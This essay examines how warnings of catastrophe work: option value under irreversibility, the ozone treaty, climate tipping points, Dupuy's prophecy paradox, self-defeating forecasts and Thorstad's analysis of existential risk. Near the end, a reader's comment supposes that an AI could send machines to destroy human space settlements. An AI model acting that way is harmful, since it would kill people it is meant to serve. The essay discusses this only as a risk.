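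In the wilderness case, the argument favours caution because the destructive step is the permanent one, but remedies can be permanent too. In *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment*, the economist Robert Pindyck observes that firms usually can't recover the money they invest but can usually delay investing, so they often do better to wait for more information. Likewise, a country that replaces its power stations to avert a danger usually can't recover the money if the danger turns out not to exist, so it may also do better to wait. Both sides in a dispute about urgency can therefore appeal to option value, and which side it favours depends on how likely and how large the permanent losses are from acting and from waiting.

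Suppose acting now costs 10 and the threat is real with a probability of 0.2. Waiting will reveal whether it is real, but if it is, there is a 25% chance that it will be too late to do anything. Otherwise the remedy still works and still costs 10. If the catastrophe would cause a loss of L, waiting costs on average

0.2 × (0.25 × L + 0.75 × 10)

That is 6.5 if the loss is 100 and 51.5 if it is 1,000. Acting now costs 10 either way, so only the larger loss justifies it.

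| Policy | Average cost if the loss is 100 | Average cost if the loss is 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Act now | 10 | 10 |
| Wait, learn the truth, act if necessary | 6.5 | 51.5 |
| Wait, learn nothing, act anyway | 15 | 60 |
| Never act | 20 | 200 |

Acting now is better than never acting in both columns, so a campaigner who offers only those two options will win the argument. With a loss of 100, doing nothing costs twice as much as the remedy. But waiting is better than either, and a warning that leaves out waiting is misleading.

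In both columns, someone who waits and learns the truth does better by 8.5 than someone who waits and learns nothing, mainly by not paying for an unnecessary remedy. But the expected damage from being too late is 5 with the smaller loss and 50 with the larger. Traeger (2014), in *On option values in environmental and resource economics*, distinguishes two quantities that are both called option value. Quasi-option value is the value of learning for someone who has already decided to wait, which is 8.5 here. The option value that Pindyck and Avinash Dixit developed for investments is the net value of waiting. In this example, it is 3.5 with the smaller loss and zero with the larger one, where waiting is a mistake.

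The case for acting now depends on the chance of being too late. If that chance were zero, waiting would cost 0.2 × 10 = 2 on average, however large the loss. Even extinction would give no reason to hurry if people were certain they could prevent it later at the same cost. With a loss of 100, acting now is the better choice only if the chance of being too late exceeds 44%. The threshold falls to 4% with a loss of 1,000, and to about 1 in 25,000 with a loss of a million. This is the best argument for early action against existential risks, but it needs limits. Treating the loss as infinite, as Schell did, means that any chance of being too late would justify any expense.

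It also explains why the three years of slack in the earlier example are less safe than they look. A government can safely use all three only if the estimates of 10 years and 7 years are exact. If the remedy might take 9 years, a government that waits two years before starting risks finishing too late.

According to *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited*, the irreversibility effect holds more widely than most economists recognise, but it fails when people are very reluctant to shift consumption from one period to another.

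### The ozone layer

In 1974, the year of Arrow and Fisher's paper, the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned about chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases then used in spray cans and refrigerators. They said the gases would drift into the upper atmosphere and release chlorine, which would destroy the ozone that shields life from ultraviolet radiation. The United States banned most CFC spray cans in 1978, but most of the world waited. In 1985 Joseph Farman, Brian Gardiner and Jonathan Shanklin of the British Antarctic Survey reported that spring ozone above their Antarctic station had fallen by about a third, a loss that the models of the time had not predicted.

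Governments signed the Montreal Protocol in September 1987, before scientists had settled what was causing the ozone hole. The treaty required industrial countries to halve their use of CFCs within about a decade and committed governments to review the limits as evidence came in. Once scientists had confirmed that chlorine was the cause, governments agreed in 1990 to end production by 2000, and in 1992 industrial countries brought the date forward to 1996. Negotiators had taken a first step they could accept even if the theory proved wrong, and had kept the option of going further.

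Ozone depletion meets all three conditions of the test. Paul Newman, Luke Oman and colleagues (2009) simulated a world in which production of ozone-destroying gases grew by 3% a year. In that world, 17% of the ozone layer was gone by 2020 and two-thirds by 2065. Under the Montreal Protocol, a 2022 United Nations assessment projected that ozone would return to its 1980 level by about 2040 over most of the world and by about 2066 over Antarctica. Countries had to act well in advance because the most common CFCs stay in the air for 50 to 100 years, but there was still enough time for action to work.

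Governments reversed their decision to allow ozone-depleting gases, and by around the end of the 1990s the amount of chlorine in the upper atmosphere had begun to fall. The ozone layer will take most of a century to recover, and the skin cancers caused by its thinning cannot be undone. The ban has proved reversible too. Emissions of one banned CFC rose again after 2012, then subsided after researchers traced much of the increase to eastern China.

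The decade of waiting before 1985 did bring information, but some of it came from damage already done, the ozone hole itself. It was not too late to act, partly because of luck. Paul Crutzen, who shared a Nobel Prize with Molina and Rowland, pointed out in his 1995 Nobel lecture that industry could have developed similar compounds based on bromine, which destroys ozone far more efficiently than chlorine. The world would then have had an ozone hole everywhere and in all seasons during the 1970s, before anyone knew what to look for. CFCs were also unusually easy to give up, much easier than fossil fuels, because few companies made them and substitutes were within reach.

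### Climate tipping points

The IPCC defines a tipping point as a critical threshold beyond which a system reorganises, "often abruptly and/or irreversibly". The usual examples are the loss of the great ice sheets, dieback of the Amazon rainforest and collapse of the Atlantic overturning circulation, the currents that carry heat towards northern Europe. Campaigners often treat these thresholds as points of no return. If they are right, only the lead-time test matters.

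Hans Joachim Schellnhuber, the physicist who came up with the emergency formula that Lenton and colleagues published, tried the sum for the 2°C limit. In Air Mail's *When is an emergency really an emergency?* (2019), he put the time left at about 30 years at best and the time needed to eliminate carbon emissions at 20 years or more. The urgency is therefore at least

20 / 30 ≈ 0.67

and the world had no more than ten years to spare. For the tipping points themselves, Lenton and colleagues reached a much bleaker result. The time left to prevent tipping might already have shrunk towards zero, while getting to net zero emissions would take 30 years at best. That puts urgency far above 1, so they concluded that people might already have lost control of whether tipping happens. The same formula gives hope or none, depending on which bad outcome the speaker has in mind.

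They still saw a reason to act. Past emissions might have committed future generations to a sea-level rise of around 10 metres, but its pace would depend on how far warming exceeded the thresholds. The rise could take 10,000 years at 1.5°C and less than 1,000 above 2°C. The harm could be irreversible while its speed remained under human control, and a slower rise would give people more time to move cities.

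Later work suggests that the point of no return often lies beyond the threshold. Ritchie, Huntingford and Cox (2025), in *Climate tipping is not instantaneous*, argue that a slow system can withstand heat above its threshold if the heat is brief compared with the time the system takes to tip. They combined published estimates of each system's threshold and timescale in a simple model and counted how many would tip. If warming settles permanently at 2°C, four to seven systems would likely tip. If it peaks at 2°C but stays above 1.5°C for only a century, two to four would likely tip. With a peak of 3°C, a century-long overshoot would most likely tip four systems, compared with eight to eleven if the heat is permanent. If warming peaks below 2.5°C and stays above 1.5°C for less than 30 years, the world might avoid tipping any of them.

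In these results, the slowest systems can look the most hopeless because some of them have the lowest thresholds, but they also leave the most time to act. In the model, they weren't committed to tipping until the overshoot had lasted nearly 1,000 years, or more than 10,000 for the Greenland ice sheet. Coral reefs have only decades. This weakens the claim that no time is left, at least for the ice. However, the model leaves out how one system's collapse can set off another, and Ritchie and colleagues did not assess whether people could bring temperatures down so fast. Reversing the trend in emissions would not be enough, because cooling at that speed would also require removing carbon dioxide from the air on a huge scale.

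Coral reefs resemble the murky lake. Global Tipping Points (2025), a report by an international group of scientists, finds that warm-water reefs are already crossing their threshold at 1.4°C of warming. Holding warming at that level would not save them. According to Planetary Security Initiative's *Report by the University of Exeter, Global Tipping Points October 2025* (2025), keeping working reefs on any meaningful scale requires warming to fall back below 1.2°C after a minimal overshoot, and eventually towards 1.0°C. A campaigner who says that limiting warming to 1.5°C would protect the reefs is therefore promising too much.

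The case for waiting also looks weaker here than in the numerical example, because waiting may not reveal the truth in time. In theory, a system close to tipping recovers more and more slowly from small disturbances, and statisticians can look for this slowing in past records. But *Ambiguity of early warning signals for climate tipping points* (Rietkerk, Skiba and colleagues, 2025) finds that such signals have limitations and can have other explanations. Abrams and colleagues add that the signal doesn't appear when a system tips because conditions change too fast for it, or because random fluctuations push it over. Someone who waits for a warning that never comes is in the third row of the table, where acting at once is the better choice in both columns.

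### The dispute over the term

Some climate scientists would rather drop the tipping-point frame. In *‘Tipping points’ confuse and can distract from urgent climate action*, Kopp, Gilmore and colleagues (2025) first object that it groups changes with little in common. Ice-sheet loss is irreversible and self-amplifying, but it is not abrupt on a human timescale. The loss of Arctic summer sea ice, the first tipping point climate scientists proposed, seems to be neither irreversible nor self-amplifying. Researchers have also applied the term to migration, electric cars and food waste.

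They also object that the word "point" suggests too much precision. A 2022 review put the threshold for the Atlantic circulation between 1.4 and 8.0°C of warming, with low confidence. In some models the circulation collapses in one run and survives in another under identical emissions, so there may be no single threshold. Yet journalists and even scientists write of "the 1.5°C tipping point", confusing a target that governments negotiated with a physical threshold. Kopp and colleagues fear that this encourages doomism, and desperate measures such as reflecting sunlight to keep warming just below 1.5°C. Scientists could also lose credibility if the world passes 1.5°C and nothing dramatic happens.

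Their claims about the audience are less secure than their claims about the science. They present several of the claims about the audience as hypotheses for others to test and acknowledge that few studies exist. In a British survey, people were more doubtful that society could respond effectively to tipping points than to climate change in general. But an experiment that described climate change to some people as involving tipping points and to others as gradual found no significant difference in whether they thought the problem controllable.

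Timothy Lenton told Grist, an environmental news site, that the critique misrepresented efforts to clarify the term and could give readers the false impression that tipping points don't exist. In his experience, the phrase helps people understand the risk. In a fuller reply, Abrams and colleagues, including Lenton, concede some points. They reserve the term for changes that have self-reinforcing feedback, a threshold and persistence, and they accept that Arctic sea ice may not qualify. They also agree that giving a single number for a threshold oversimplifies. Depending on temperature, rainfall and fire, the Amazon might survive the loss of half its trees or collapse after losing a fifth. They think this strengthens the case for precaution, because nobody can be sure of staying on the safe side of a threshold that varies.

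Börner and Dijkstra go further and remove irreversibility from the definition. They define a tipping event as a persistent, disproportionate change driven by a self-amplifying process, and some such events are reversible. They also distinguish tipping from crossing the threshold, because a system can tip long after it crosses, or return in time to avoid tipping. Their definition would make the term more accurate but less useful as an alarm, since "the climate has passed a tipping point" would no longer imply permanent loss.

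The two camps disagree less about policy than about vocabulary. Ripple, Wolf and colleagues (2026), in *The risk of a hothouse Earth trajectory*, argue that uncertain thresholds make precaution essential, because crossing them could commit the planet to much greater and possibly irreversible warming. Kopp and colleagues reply to this sort of argument that science can identify no boundary between today's dangerous climate and a catastrophic one, so every fraction of a degree matters. Both can be right. Suppose the threshold for the Atlantic circulation is equally likely to lie anywhere between 1.4 and 8.0°C. Each extra tenth of a degree then adds

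0.1 / (8.0 − 1.4) ≈ 1.5%

to the chance of having crossed it, at 1.5°C and at 3.5°C alike. That is a strong reason to cut emissions now and no reason at all to name a final date. Scientific American reported that Kopp and colleagues still see a use for tipping points in public messages, provided that scientists are clearer about their definitions and their uncertainty. A warning about the Greenland ice sheet could meet that standard by giving the range of temperatures at which it might tip, how long people would have to cool the planet again, and how many centuries the melting would take.

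## Does warning of a catastrophe that can be averted make the warning false?

In the Bible, God sends the prophet Jonah to Nineveh, an Assyrian city whose people have angered him. Jonah announces that the city will be overthrown in forty days. He doesn't mention sin or offer a way out. The people fast and put on sackcloth anyway, and their king orders them to give up their evil ways in case God relents. God spares the city, and Jonah is so upset that he asks to die.

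Jonah's prophecy that Nineveh would be overthrown failed because the city's people believed it. It can be defended as a threat with an unstated condition. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prophecy*, many biblical prophecies say that a nation will perish if it does not do a certain thing. Nineveh's king evidently hoped that this was one of them. Some readers instead defend the prophecy on the grounds that the Hebrew word for "overthrown" can also mean "changed", and the city did change. This defence is weaker because, as Bible Study Tools' *Jonah 3 Footnotes* points out, the Ninevites took the message as a threat of destruction.

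The philosopher Hans Jonas thought that a failed prediction of disaster could be to the prophet's credit. "The prophecy of doom is made to avert its coming," he wrote in *The Imperative of Responsibility*, so it would be very unjust to mock the alarmists later because things did not turn out so badly. "To have been wrong may have been their merit." The "may" matters because the disaster would also fail to arrive if the alarmists had simply been mistaken.

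### Dupuy's fixed future

The French philosopher Jean-Pierre Dupuy, who quotes these lines in *Enlightened Doomsaying and the Concern for the Future*, thinks Jonas's prophet is in a more awkward position than Jonas suggests, because to succeed he must publicly announce a future that he knows his words will prevent. Dupuy set out his solution, "enlightened doomsaying", in a 2002 book that appeared in English in 2023. Childs notes in *Making Catastrophe 'Possible'*, a review of the translation, that one chapter is subtitled "Jonah vs. Jonas". Dupuy reads Jonah as fleeing because he foresaw that he would become a false prophet. But Jonah gives a different motive in the biblical text, where he complains that he knew God was merciful. Peleg (2022), in *The Book of Jonah*, concludes from this complaint that Jonah wanted Nineveh to be punished.

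In *Rational Choice before the Apocalypse*, Dupuy starts from the claim that people fail to act against catastrophes because they cannot believe in them, even when they know enough. His example is the philosopher Henri Bergson, who recalled that until August 1914 a war with Germany had seemed to him both probable and impossible. Prevention makes the problem worse, because a catastrophe that people prevent never becomes real to them, and their efforts then look unnecessary.

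Dupuy blames the way people think about time. They picture the future as a tree with many branches, only one of which will become real. He calls this "occurring time". A catastrophe on one branch is merely possible, and people assume they will end up on another. He proposes that they instead treat the future as fixed and look back at the present from it, which he calls "projected time". Past and future then form a loop, in which people react to the future they expect and their reactions bring it about.

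He takes an illustration from the German philosopher Günther Anders's retelling of the biblical flood. Noah is tired of announcing a flood that nobody takes seriously, so he puts on sackcloth and ashes, which only someone mourning a child or a wife was allowed to wear. A crowd gathers and asks who has died. He tells them that they have, and when they ask when it happened, he answers, "Tomorrow." He says that the day after tomorrow, the flood will be something that has been. That evening a carpenter knocks at his door and offers to help build an ark, "so that it may become false".

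Noah persuades the carpenter by speaking of the flood as a fact, and the carpenter responds by trying to make it untrue. Dupuy's loop cannot work like this, because a future is fixed only if people's reactions to the announcement produce what was announced. People can react that way to a future they want. After the Second World War, French economic planners tried to agree on a picture of the economy that was attractive enough to be worth pursuing and credible enough that firms and officials would act on it and so make it come true. But people who believe in a coming catastrophe will stop it, and if they believed it and could not stop it, there would be no point in telling them.

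So Dupuy wants people to share an image of the future that is repulsive and credible enough to make them prevent it, "barring an accident", and does not make the catastrophe itself the fixed point. He gives the accident a very small probability, ε (epsilon), so deterrence works with probability 1 − ε. He insists that it works only because ε is greater than zero. If the catastrophe had no place in the future, nothing would frighten people into avoiding it.

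In ordinary terms, people stay careful only while some danger remains. Dupuy applies this idea to the Cold War in his 2020 article *Les paradoxes de la prophétie de malheur*. The world came very close to nuclear war dozens of times, and Robert McNamara, the American defence secretary during the Cuban Missile Crisis, concluded that it had survived by luck. Dupuy suggests that the near misses may also have helped prevent war by keeping leaders from growing complacent. This cannot be tested, because there was only one Cold War. The suggestion also does not depend on a fixed future, since a near miss can frighten even a leader who thinks that war is merely possible.

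### Three objections

The most obvious objection to Dupuy is that he contradicts himself when he tells people both that a catastrophe belongs to the future and that they can avoid it. Shores (2022) reconstructs his reply in *Diabolical Diagramming*. The doomsayer predicts that the catastrophe will have happened by some later date. Dupuy lets the truth of this prediction depend on when someone makes it, so it can be true today and become false if the date arrives without a catastrophe. Shores accepts that this removes the contradiction, but asks whether comparing a record of such predictions with what happened would bring back the branching time that Dupuy wanted to replace.

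The reply also excuses too much. A preacher who announces every January that the world will end by December could say that each prediction was true when he made it. Most people want to distinguish him from a scientist whose warning led to a treaty, and Dupuy's rule makes that harder.

Another objection is that people may see no reason to act if the future is fixed. Dupuy himself makes this objection to the French "collapsologists", writers who predict the collapse of industrial civilisation. One of them, Yves Cochet, wrote in 2019 that collapse was certain within a few years of 2030 and that nobody could change its course more than marginally. Dupuy thinks that such predictions discourage people and so make the collapse more likely. He quotes the philosopher Karl Jaspers, who wrote that people who are certain of war help to bring it about, and that those certain of peace also drift into war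 because they become careless.

Dupuy answers the charge by distinguishing "certain" from "necessary". An event is certain if people can be sure of it beforehand. It is necessary if, once it has happened, it becomes true that it was always bound to happen. Others have attributed to him the view that people have the best chance of avoiding a catastrophe if they believe it is certain, but he calls that view absurd. The distinction may be sound, but a campaigner would probably struggle to convey it in a headline. An audience told "this will happen" is likely to take it to mean what Cochet said.

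Shores's main objection is that projected time works in practice only if people coordinate their behaviour around a shared picture of the future, and some of the most powerful people do not want to. Companies that profit from fossil fuels have no reason to adopt a way of thinking that would put them out of business, and some rich people plan to shelter from the consequences. Anyone who notices this may give up. Shores prefers to treat the future as undecided and worth fighting over, and also asks why people who accept a fixed future shouldn't choose one without a catastrophe.

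By 2020 Dupuy had come to recommend announcing a future in which people avoid the disaster, with the disaster visible only as a watermark. He also no longer thought that the catastrophe's place in the future could have a probability, since probabilities assume alternatives and a necessary future has none. This version is less likely to make people despair, and it is much closer to an ordinary plan that includes a reminder of what happens if people stop following it.

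### The conditional warning

A simpler answer to Jonah's problem is to state the condition. The warning "If Nineveh does not repent, it will fall" stays true when the city repents and survives. Such a warning can describe the danger as both near and preventable, as the test for consistency requires.

Dupuy gives the example of Bison futé, a French service that tells drivers how heavy the holiday traffic will be if they do not change their plans. If many of them leave a day earlier and the roads stay clear, the service has not made a mistake. Dupuy accepts that such announcements raise no logical problem, but he does not count them as prophecies, because a prophet claims to describe the one future that will happen. He objects to them because he thinks a merely possible disaster does not move people to act.

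Dupuy's claim is about how people behave, so a theory of time cannot establish it. Warnings about the ozone layer count against it, because they were conditional and governments still acted on them. The slow response to climate change fits the claim better, but it has other possible explanations, such as the cost of replacing fossil fuels and the temptation to let other countries pay.

One weakness of conditional warnings is that events may never test them. In *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*, Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025) distinguish two ways a conditional forecast can be correct. It is observationally correct if it is right about the conditions that can arise once people have heard it, and counterfactually correct if it is right about those that cannot. Once Nineveh repents, nobody can observe what would have happened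 otherwise. A sceptic can then mistake a successful warning for a false alarm, and a careless alarmist can claim to have averted a catastrophe that was never coming. Outsiders have to judge the warning by indirect evidence, such as whether the mechanism is well understood and what happened in similar places where people did nothing.

The condition also has to cover everything people might do in response to the forecast. Suppose a health agency predicts that infections will soar unless the government closes schools. The government leaves them open, but the forecast frightens people into staying at home, and infections fall. The forecast was wrong because its condition mentioned only one of the ways it could change the outcome. Boeken and colleagues prove that, if we know only which factors influence which, a correct conditional forecast is guaranteed to exist only when its condition covers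 every route by which the forecast can affect the outcome. "If nobody does anything differently" would have been a safer condition for the agency, but less useful to a minister deciding whether to close schools.

### When the forecast changes the risk

Publishing a single, all-things-considered estimate of how likely a catastrophe is can make the estimate wrong if people act differently because of it. In 1928 the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that this effect made economic forecasting impossible, because any forecast with enough authority would change the economy it described.

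Two papers from 1954 showed that he had gone too far. One was by the economist Herbert Simon, who studied election forecasts, and the other was *The Predictability of Social Events*, by Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, who studied prices. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction*, give a simple version of their argument. Let q be the probability that a forecaster announces and R(q) the true probability once people have reacted. The announcement is accurate if

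q = R(q)

Suppose the chance of a catastrophe is 80% if nobody worries about it, and that each extra percentage point in the announcement makes people do enough to lower the true risk by 0.7 points. Then R(q) = 0.8 − 0.7q, and the accurate announcement is

q = 0.8 − 0.7q
q = 0.8 / 1.7 ≈ 0.47

| Announced probability | True probability after people react |
|---|---|
| 0% | 80% |
| 24% | 63% |
| 47% | 47% |
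| 80% | 24% |
| 100% | 10% |

A forecaster who privately calculates a risk of 80% and publishes that figure will lower the risk to 24% and seem to have exaggerated. If the forecaster then corrects the figure to 24%, people relax and the risk rises to 63%. The published figure swings less with each further correction and settles at 47%, the only figure that stays accurate after everyone has heard it.

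An accurate number exists here because the response is continuous, meaning that a small change in the announced probability changes the risk only slightly. On a graph of the true probability against the announced one, an unbroken line from the left edge to the right must meet the diagonal, where the two are equal.

If the response to a warning changes abruptly at some threshold, there may be no probability that stays accurate once it is announced. Suppose a government acts only when the announced probability is above 50%, and that acting cuts the risk from 80% to 10%. An announcement of 50% or less is too low because the risk stays at 80%, while one above 50% is too high because the government acts and the risk falls to 10%. More skill or data would not help. Boeken and colleagues call this sort of problem the prophet's dilemma and describe a similar one for Covid-19, in which officials order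 social distancing only if the forecast probability of a large outbreak exceeds one half.

The problem can disappear when the government's threshold for acting is uncertain. If the threshold is equally likely to lie anywhere between 40% and 60%, the chance that the government acts rises smoothly across that range, and an announcement of about 49% is accurate. A large public whose members become alarmed at different levels would have a similar effect. The problem therefore matters most when one decision-maker follows a known rule.

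A conditional forecast can prompt action without becoming false. "80% if the government does nothing, 10% if it acts" stays correct whichever the government does, as long as the forecast affects the risk only by influencing that choice.

But an exaggerated forecast can make people safer than an accurate one. In the first example, accurately announcing a 47% risk leaves the risk at 47%, while falsely announcing 100% would reduce it to 10%. A forecaster who cares more about survival than about accuracy therefore has a reason to exaggerate, at least while people still believe the forecasts.

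Rewarding forecasters for accuracy does not fully solve this. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (2023) proves that, under fairly mild assumptions, the announcement that earns the best score is almost never the self-consistent one, meaning the one that matches the true risk after people respond to it. A common scoring method penalises the squared difference between the announced probability and the outcome (1 for a disaster, 0 for none). Suppose that announcing a probability q makes the true risk 0.3 − 0.5q. The accurate announcement is then 20%, but a forecaster would get a better average score by announcing 27.5%, which lowers the true risk to about 16%. That announcement is less accurate, but it scores better because it makes disaster rarer and the outcome therefore easier to predict.

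Forecasts can also push events towards what they describe. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) gives the example of Moore's law, the observation that the number of components on a computer chip doubles at regular intervals. It became a target for the whole industry because every firm knew it would fall behind if it failed to keep pace. Similarly, predictions that AI will soon match human abilities can speed up its development by attracting money and talent, but they can also prompt regulation. A campaigner who warns that dangerous AI is only a few years away may therefore hasten or delay its arrival, depending on whether investors or governments respond more strongly.

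### Sleepwalk bias

Stefan Schubert (2016), in *Sleepwalk bias, self-defeating predictions and existential risk*, argues that people often underestimate how much others will do to avoid a disaster they can see coming. He calls this sleepwalk bias, because such forecasts assume that people will sleepwalk into the disaster. His examples include Marx's prediction that the ruling classes would fail to prevent a revolution, forecasts that the world would run out of resources, and fears that computers would fail at the start of 2000.

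Schubert suggests two causes. One is that extending a trend is easier than working out how people will interrupt it. The other is that speakers don't clearly separate predictions of what they think will happen from warnings about what will happen unless people act. He adds that speakers may have a motive for blurring the two, because a flat prediction of disaster is more alarming than a conditional one. Everyone knows that somebody will do something, so "if no action is taken, there will be a disaster" describes a situation that nobody expects.

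This is a more practical argument for Dupuy's conclusion. An honest unconditional prediction has to account for the response it will provoke, so in the first example it would be 47%. A speaker who gives 80% as an unconditional prediction is exaggerating, and one who says 80% is the risk if nobody acts is again giving a conditional warning.

There is little evidence for sleepwalk bias. Schubert's examples are cases where the worst did not happen, and readers of the post responded with the First World War, the *Titanic* and the financial crisis of 2008. Schubert replied that people certainly do sleepwalk into disasters, but less often than others predict. Testing that claim would require a representative sample of past predictions rather than memorable examples from either side.

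Schubert later listed conditions that make sleepwalking more likely. The disaster may arrive too fast for people to react, or be hard to observe beforehand, as he thought might be true of advanced AI. Voters may have more immediate concerns, as with climate change. Countries may be in conflict, or each may hope that others will bear the cost. The problem may be technically harder than it first seemed. Forecasters should therefore expect a strong response to some dangers and a weak one to others.

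If people who study existential risk share this bias, their estimates are somewhat too high. This may not apply to Ord's estimate of one in six, which already allows for serious efforts to reduce the danger. Schubert also warned against relaxing, because optimistic forecasts can be self-defeating as easily as pessimistic ones.

*Predictions about catastrophic risks are often self-defeating*, an essay that builds on Schubert's, suggests that different assumptions about how people will respond may explain some of the disagreement over AI. Two experts may agree that the risk is 80% if governments do nothing and 10% if they regulate strictly. But if one thinks strict regulation is 90% likely and the other 20%, their overall estimates will be 17% and 66%. If each published the two conditional figures as well as the total, readers could see that they disagree only about what governments will do.

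### Tragic and comic stories

A warning also tells a story, and the kind of story affects whether an audience thinks it can change the ending. In *Arguing the Apocalypse* (1994), the rhetoric scholar Stephen O'Leary distinguished tragic from comic accounts of the end of the world. In a tragic account, evil is a matter of guilt, and fate has already settled the ending. In a comic account, which need not be funny, evil is a matter of error, and the ending stays open because people can recognise and correct their mistakes.

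In 2009, Christina Foust and William O'Shannon Murphy applied the distinction between tragic and comic stories of catastrophe to American press coverage of global warming. They argued that tragic versions present the catastrophe as beyond human control and may discourage readers from acting, and they recommended comic versions, which leave room for human choice. They studied the articles but did not measure their effect on readers.

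Dupuy deliberately adopts a tragic view, writing that his way of thinking about doom is the one that underlies Greek tragedy. Oedipus kills his father at a crossroads by accident, but also because he was fated to. His parents believed the prophecy and tried to prevent it, but failed. A campaigner needs the audience to believe that prevention can work, so the book of Jonah is a better model. Although the ending leaves the prophet unhappy, the people of Nineveh recognise their mistake in time.

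## Does a high risk today make reducing it more valuable?

Advocates often say both that existential risk is very high (Ord puts it at one in six this century) and that reducing it now has enormous value because humanity could have a very long future. The philosopher David Thorstad argues in *High risk, low reward* that these claims conflict, although the first seems to support the second because people usually do more about probable threats. If a high risk continues century after century, humanity probably has little future left to save, so the claims are compatible only if the risk later falls.

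### If the risk stays constant

Thorstad begins with a simple model that he takes from Ord. Every century of human existence has the same value, v, and carries the same risk of extinction, r. Humanity has a probability of (1 − r) of surviving one century, (1 − r)² of surviving two, and so on, so the expected value of the future is

v(1 − r) + v(1 − r)² + v(1 − r)³ + … = v(1 − r)/r

That comes to 4v if the risk is 20% per century and 49v if it is 2%.

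Suppose a programme halves this century's risk and leaves later centuries as they were. If the risk is 20%, the chance of getting through this century rises from 80% to 90%. Getting through is worth 5v, one century plus the four that humanity can then expect, so the programme is worth

0.1 × 5v = 0.5v

If the risk is 2%, the chance of survival rises only from 98% to 99%, but there is ten times as much future to gain:

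0.01 × 50v = 0.5v

The two effects cancel. Cutting this century's risk r by a fraction f raises the chance of survival by f × r, and survival is worth v/r, so the gain is f × v whatever r is. Even eliminating this century's risk gains only v, the value of one century.

A higher risk makes each percentage-point reduction less valuable. A one-point reduction is worth 0.05v if the risk is 20% and 0.5v if it is 2%.

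Reducing risk is still worth less when the risk is high, even if each century is worth more than the last. If the values of successive centuries grow as 1, 2, 3 and so on, a 10% cut in this century's risk is worth 0.5v when the risk is 20% and 5v when it is 2%. If the values grow as 1, 4, 9, the figures are 4.5v and 495v, so faster growth widens the gap. Thorstad also considers a programme that cuts the risk by 10% in every future century. Even this is worth only five-ninths of a century when the starting risk is 20%.

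The work still has value. Half of v equals the value of everything good in half a century of human life, and Thorstad accepts that the world may be spending too little on these risks. He denies that the value is astronomical, which matters when advocates use that claim to rank tiny reductions in risk above everything else. Under the simple model, lowering this century's risk by a trillionth of itself is worth a trillionth of a century, and lifting several people out of poverty may be worth more.

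In *The Paradox of Doom*, the economists Growiec and Prettner (2025) conclude that acknowledging a higher extinction risk makes people more impatient, and so less willing to invest in preventing extinction. People discount the future partly because they may not live to enjoy it. Those who care about their descendants can partly offset their own death by having children, but extinction would kill the children too.

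The effect is probably small at the levels of risk that most advocates discuss. A one-in-six risk per century is about 0.18% a year, while macroeconomic models typically discount the future by around 5% a year. Growiec and Prettner assume a constant extinction risk, as in the simple model, so their result is much weaker if the danger is temporary.

### If the risk falls

The time of perils hypothesis, which takes its name from a phrase of the astronomer Carl Sagan, predicts that the risk will fall. Suppose the risk is 20% this century and 0.1% in every later one. Humanity can then expect 999 more centuries if it survives this one, so survival is worth 1,000v, and halving today's risk is worth

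0.1 × 1,000v = 100v

That is 200 times as much as under a constant risk. Today's risk also matters again, since halving it would be worth only 10v if it were 2% instead of 20%. A high risk today therefore makes a proportional cut more valuable, provided that today's risk is only weak evidence of the later risk.

The period of danger has to be short, though. Thorstad's formula gives these values for halving this century's risk when the risk stays at 20% until the danger ends:

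| Risk per century afterwards | Danger lasts 1 century | 2 centuries | 5 centuries | 10 centuries | 20 centuries | 50 centuries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10v | 8v | 4v | 1.8v | 0.6v | 0.5v |
| 0.1% | 100v | 80v | 41v | 14v | 1.9v | 0.5v |
| 0.01% | 1,000v | 800v | 410v | 135v | 15v | 0.5v |

Thorstad explains the pattern with a personal example. Someone who faces a 20% chance of dying on each day of one weekend, but can expect a long life if they survive, should spend a lot on surviving the weekend. Someone who faces the same daily chance for a year will almost certainly die whatever they do, and would do better to enjoy the time they have.

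Campaigners who warn that technology will keep making the world more dangerous therefore weaken the case for saving the long-term future, even though their warning may sound more urgent than one about a temporary period of high risk.

### Reasons to expect a fall

Sagan thought that humanity had become powerful without becoming wise enough to handle its power. He wrote that some civilisations would limit what they did with their technology and survive, and that others would perish. The philosopher Derek Parfit similarly thought that humanity would survive its most dangerous and decisive period if people acted wisely over the next few centuries, and that their descendants could then spread through the galaxy. Ord compares humanity to a young person who may grow out of recklessness by acquiring virtues such as prudence and patience.

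Thorstad thinks the appeal to wisdom lacks detail, so he tests it using the example of unity. A united humanity would care about everyone's safety, whereas a single country cares mainly about its own people's. But several countries already contain at least 5% of the world's people, so for them unity would make prevention at most twenty times as important, which is much less than the pessimist needs.

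Space settlement would protect humanity from asteroids and supervolcanoes, which are unlikely to hit two planets in quick succession. But Ord puts all natural risks at only one in ten thousand this century. He worries most about engineered diseases and AI, and Thorstad doubts that a few colonists on Mars would be safe from either. Matthew Rendall (2024), in *Space settlement and the time of perils*, replies that some settlers would leave to get away from everyone else, and might cut off contact. Only a minority of settlements would have to survive for humanity to have a long future. One reader pointed out that a spacecraft can already reach Pluto in about ten years, so an AI could send a machine to destroy such settlements.

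Thorstad takes an economic argument by Leopold Aschenbrenner more seriously. As people get richer, extra consumption adds less to their lives and they have more to lose, so they should spend a growing share of their wealth on safety. In Aschenbrenner's model, risk may rise for centuries before this spending drives it towards zero. Thorstad objects that the model ties risk to consumption, whereas pessimists mostly fear new technology. Safety research can be dangerous too, since a device that deflects asteroids from the Earth could also send one towards it. The model also assumes that societies spend the right amount on safety, but each country would rather leave the cost to others.

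Carl Shulman, a researcher on existential risk, expects technology to help much more. *Time of perils*, a reference entry on an online effective altruism forum, lists his reasons, including cheap detection and sterilisation to stop engineered germs, local production that could restart after a disaster, and AI that reliably shares human aims and could enforce a ban on weapons of mass destruction for billions of years.

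Thorstad leaves AI out of his paper, saying it raises too many questions to settle there. This is a large gap, because AI makes up most of Ord's estimate and is one of the main reasons people give for expecting safety later. In *Extinction risk and longtermism*, a second reply, Rendall distinguishes two kinds of danger. Nuclear war is a "state risk", which lasts as long as the weapons exist. Superintelligent AI may be a "transition risk", which people face once and then leave behind. If so, adding the same danger to every future century exaggerates the total.

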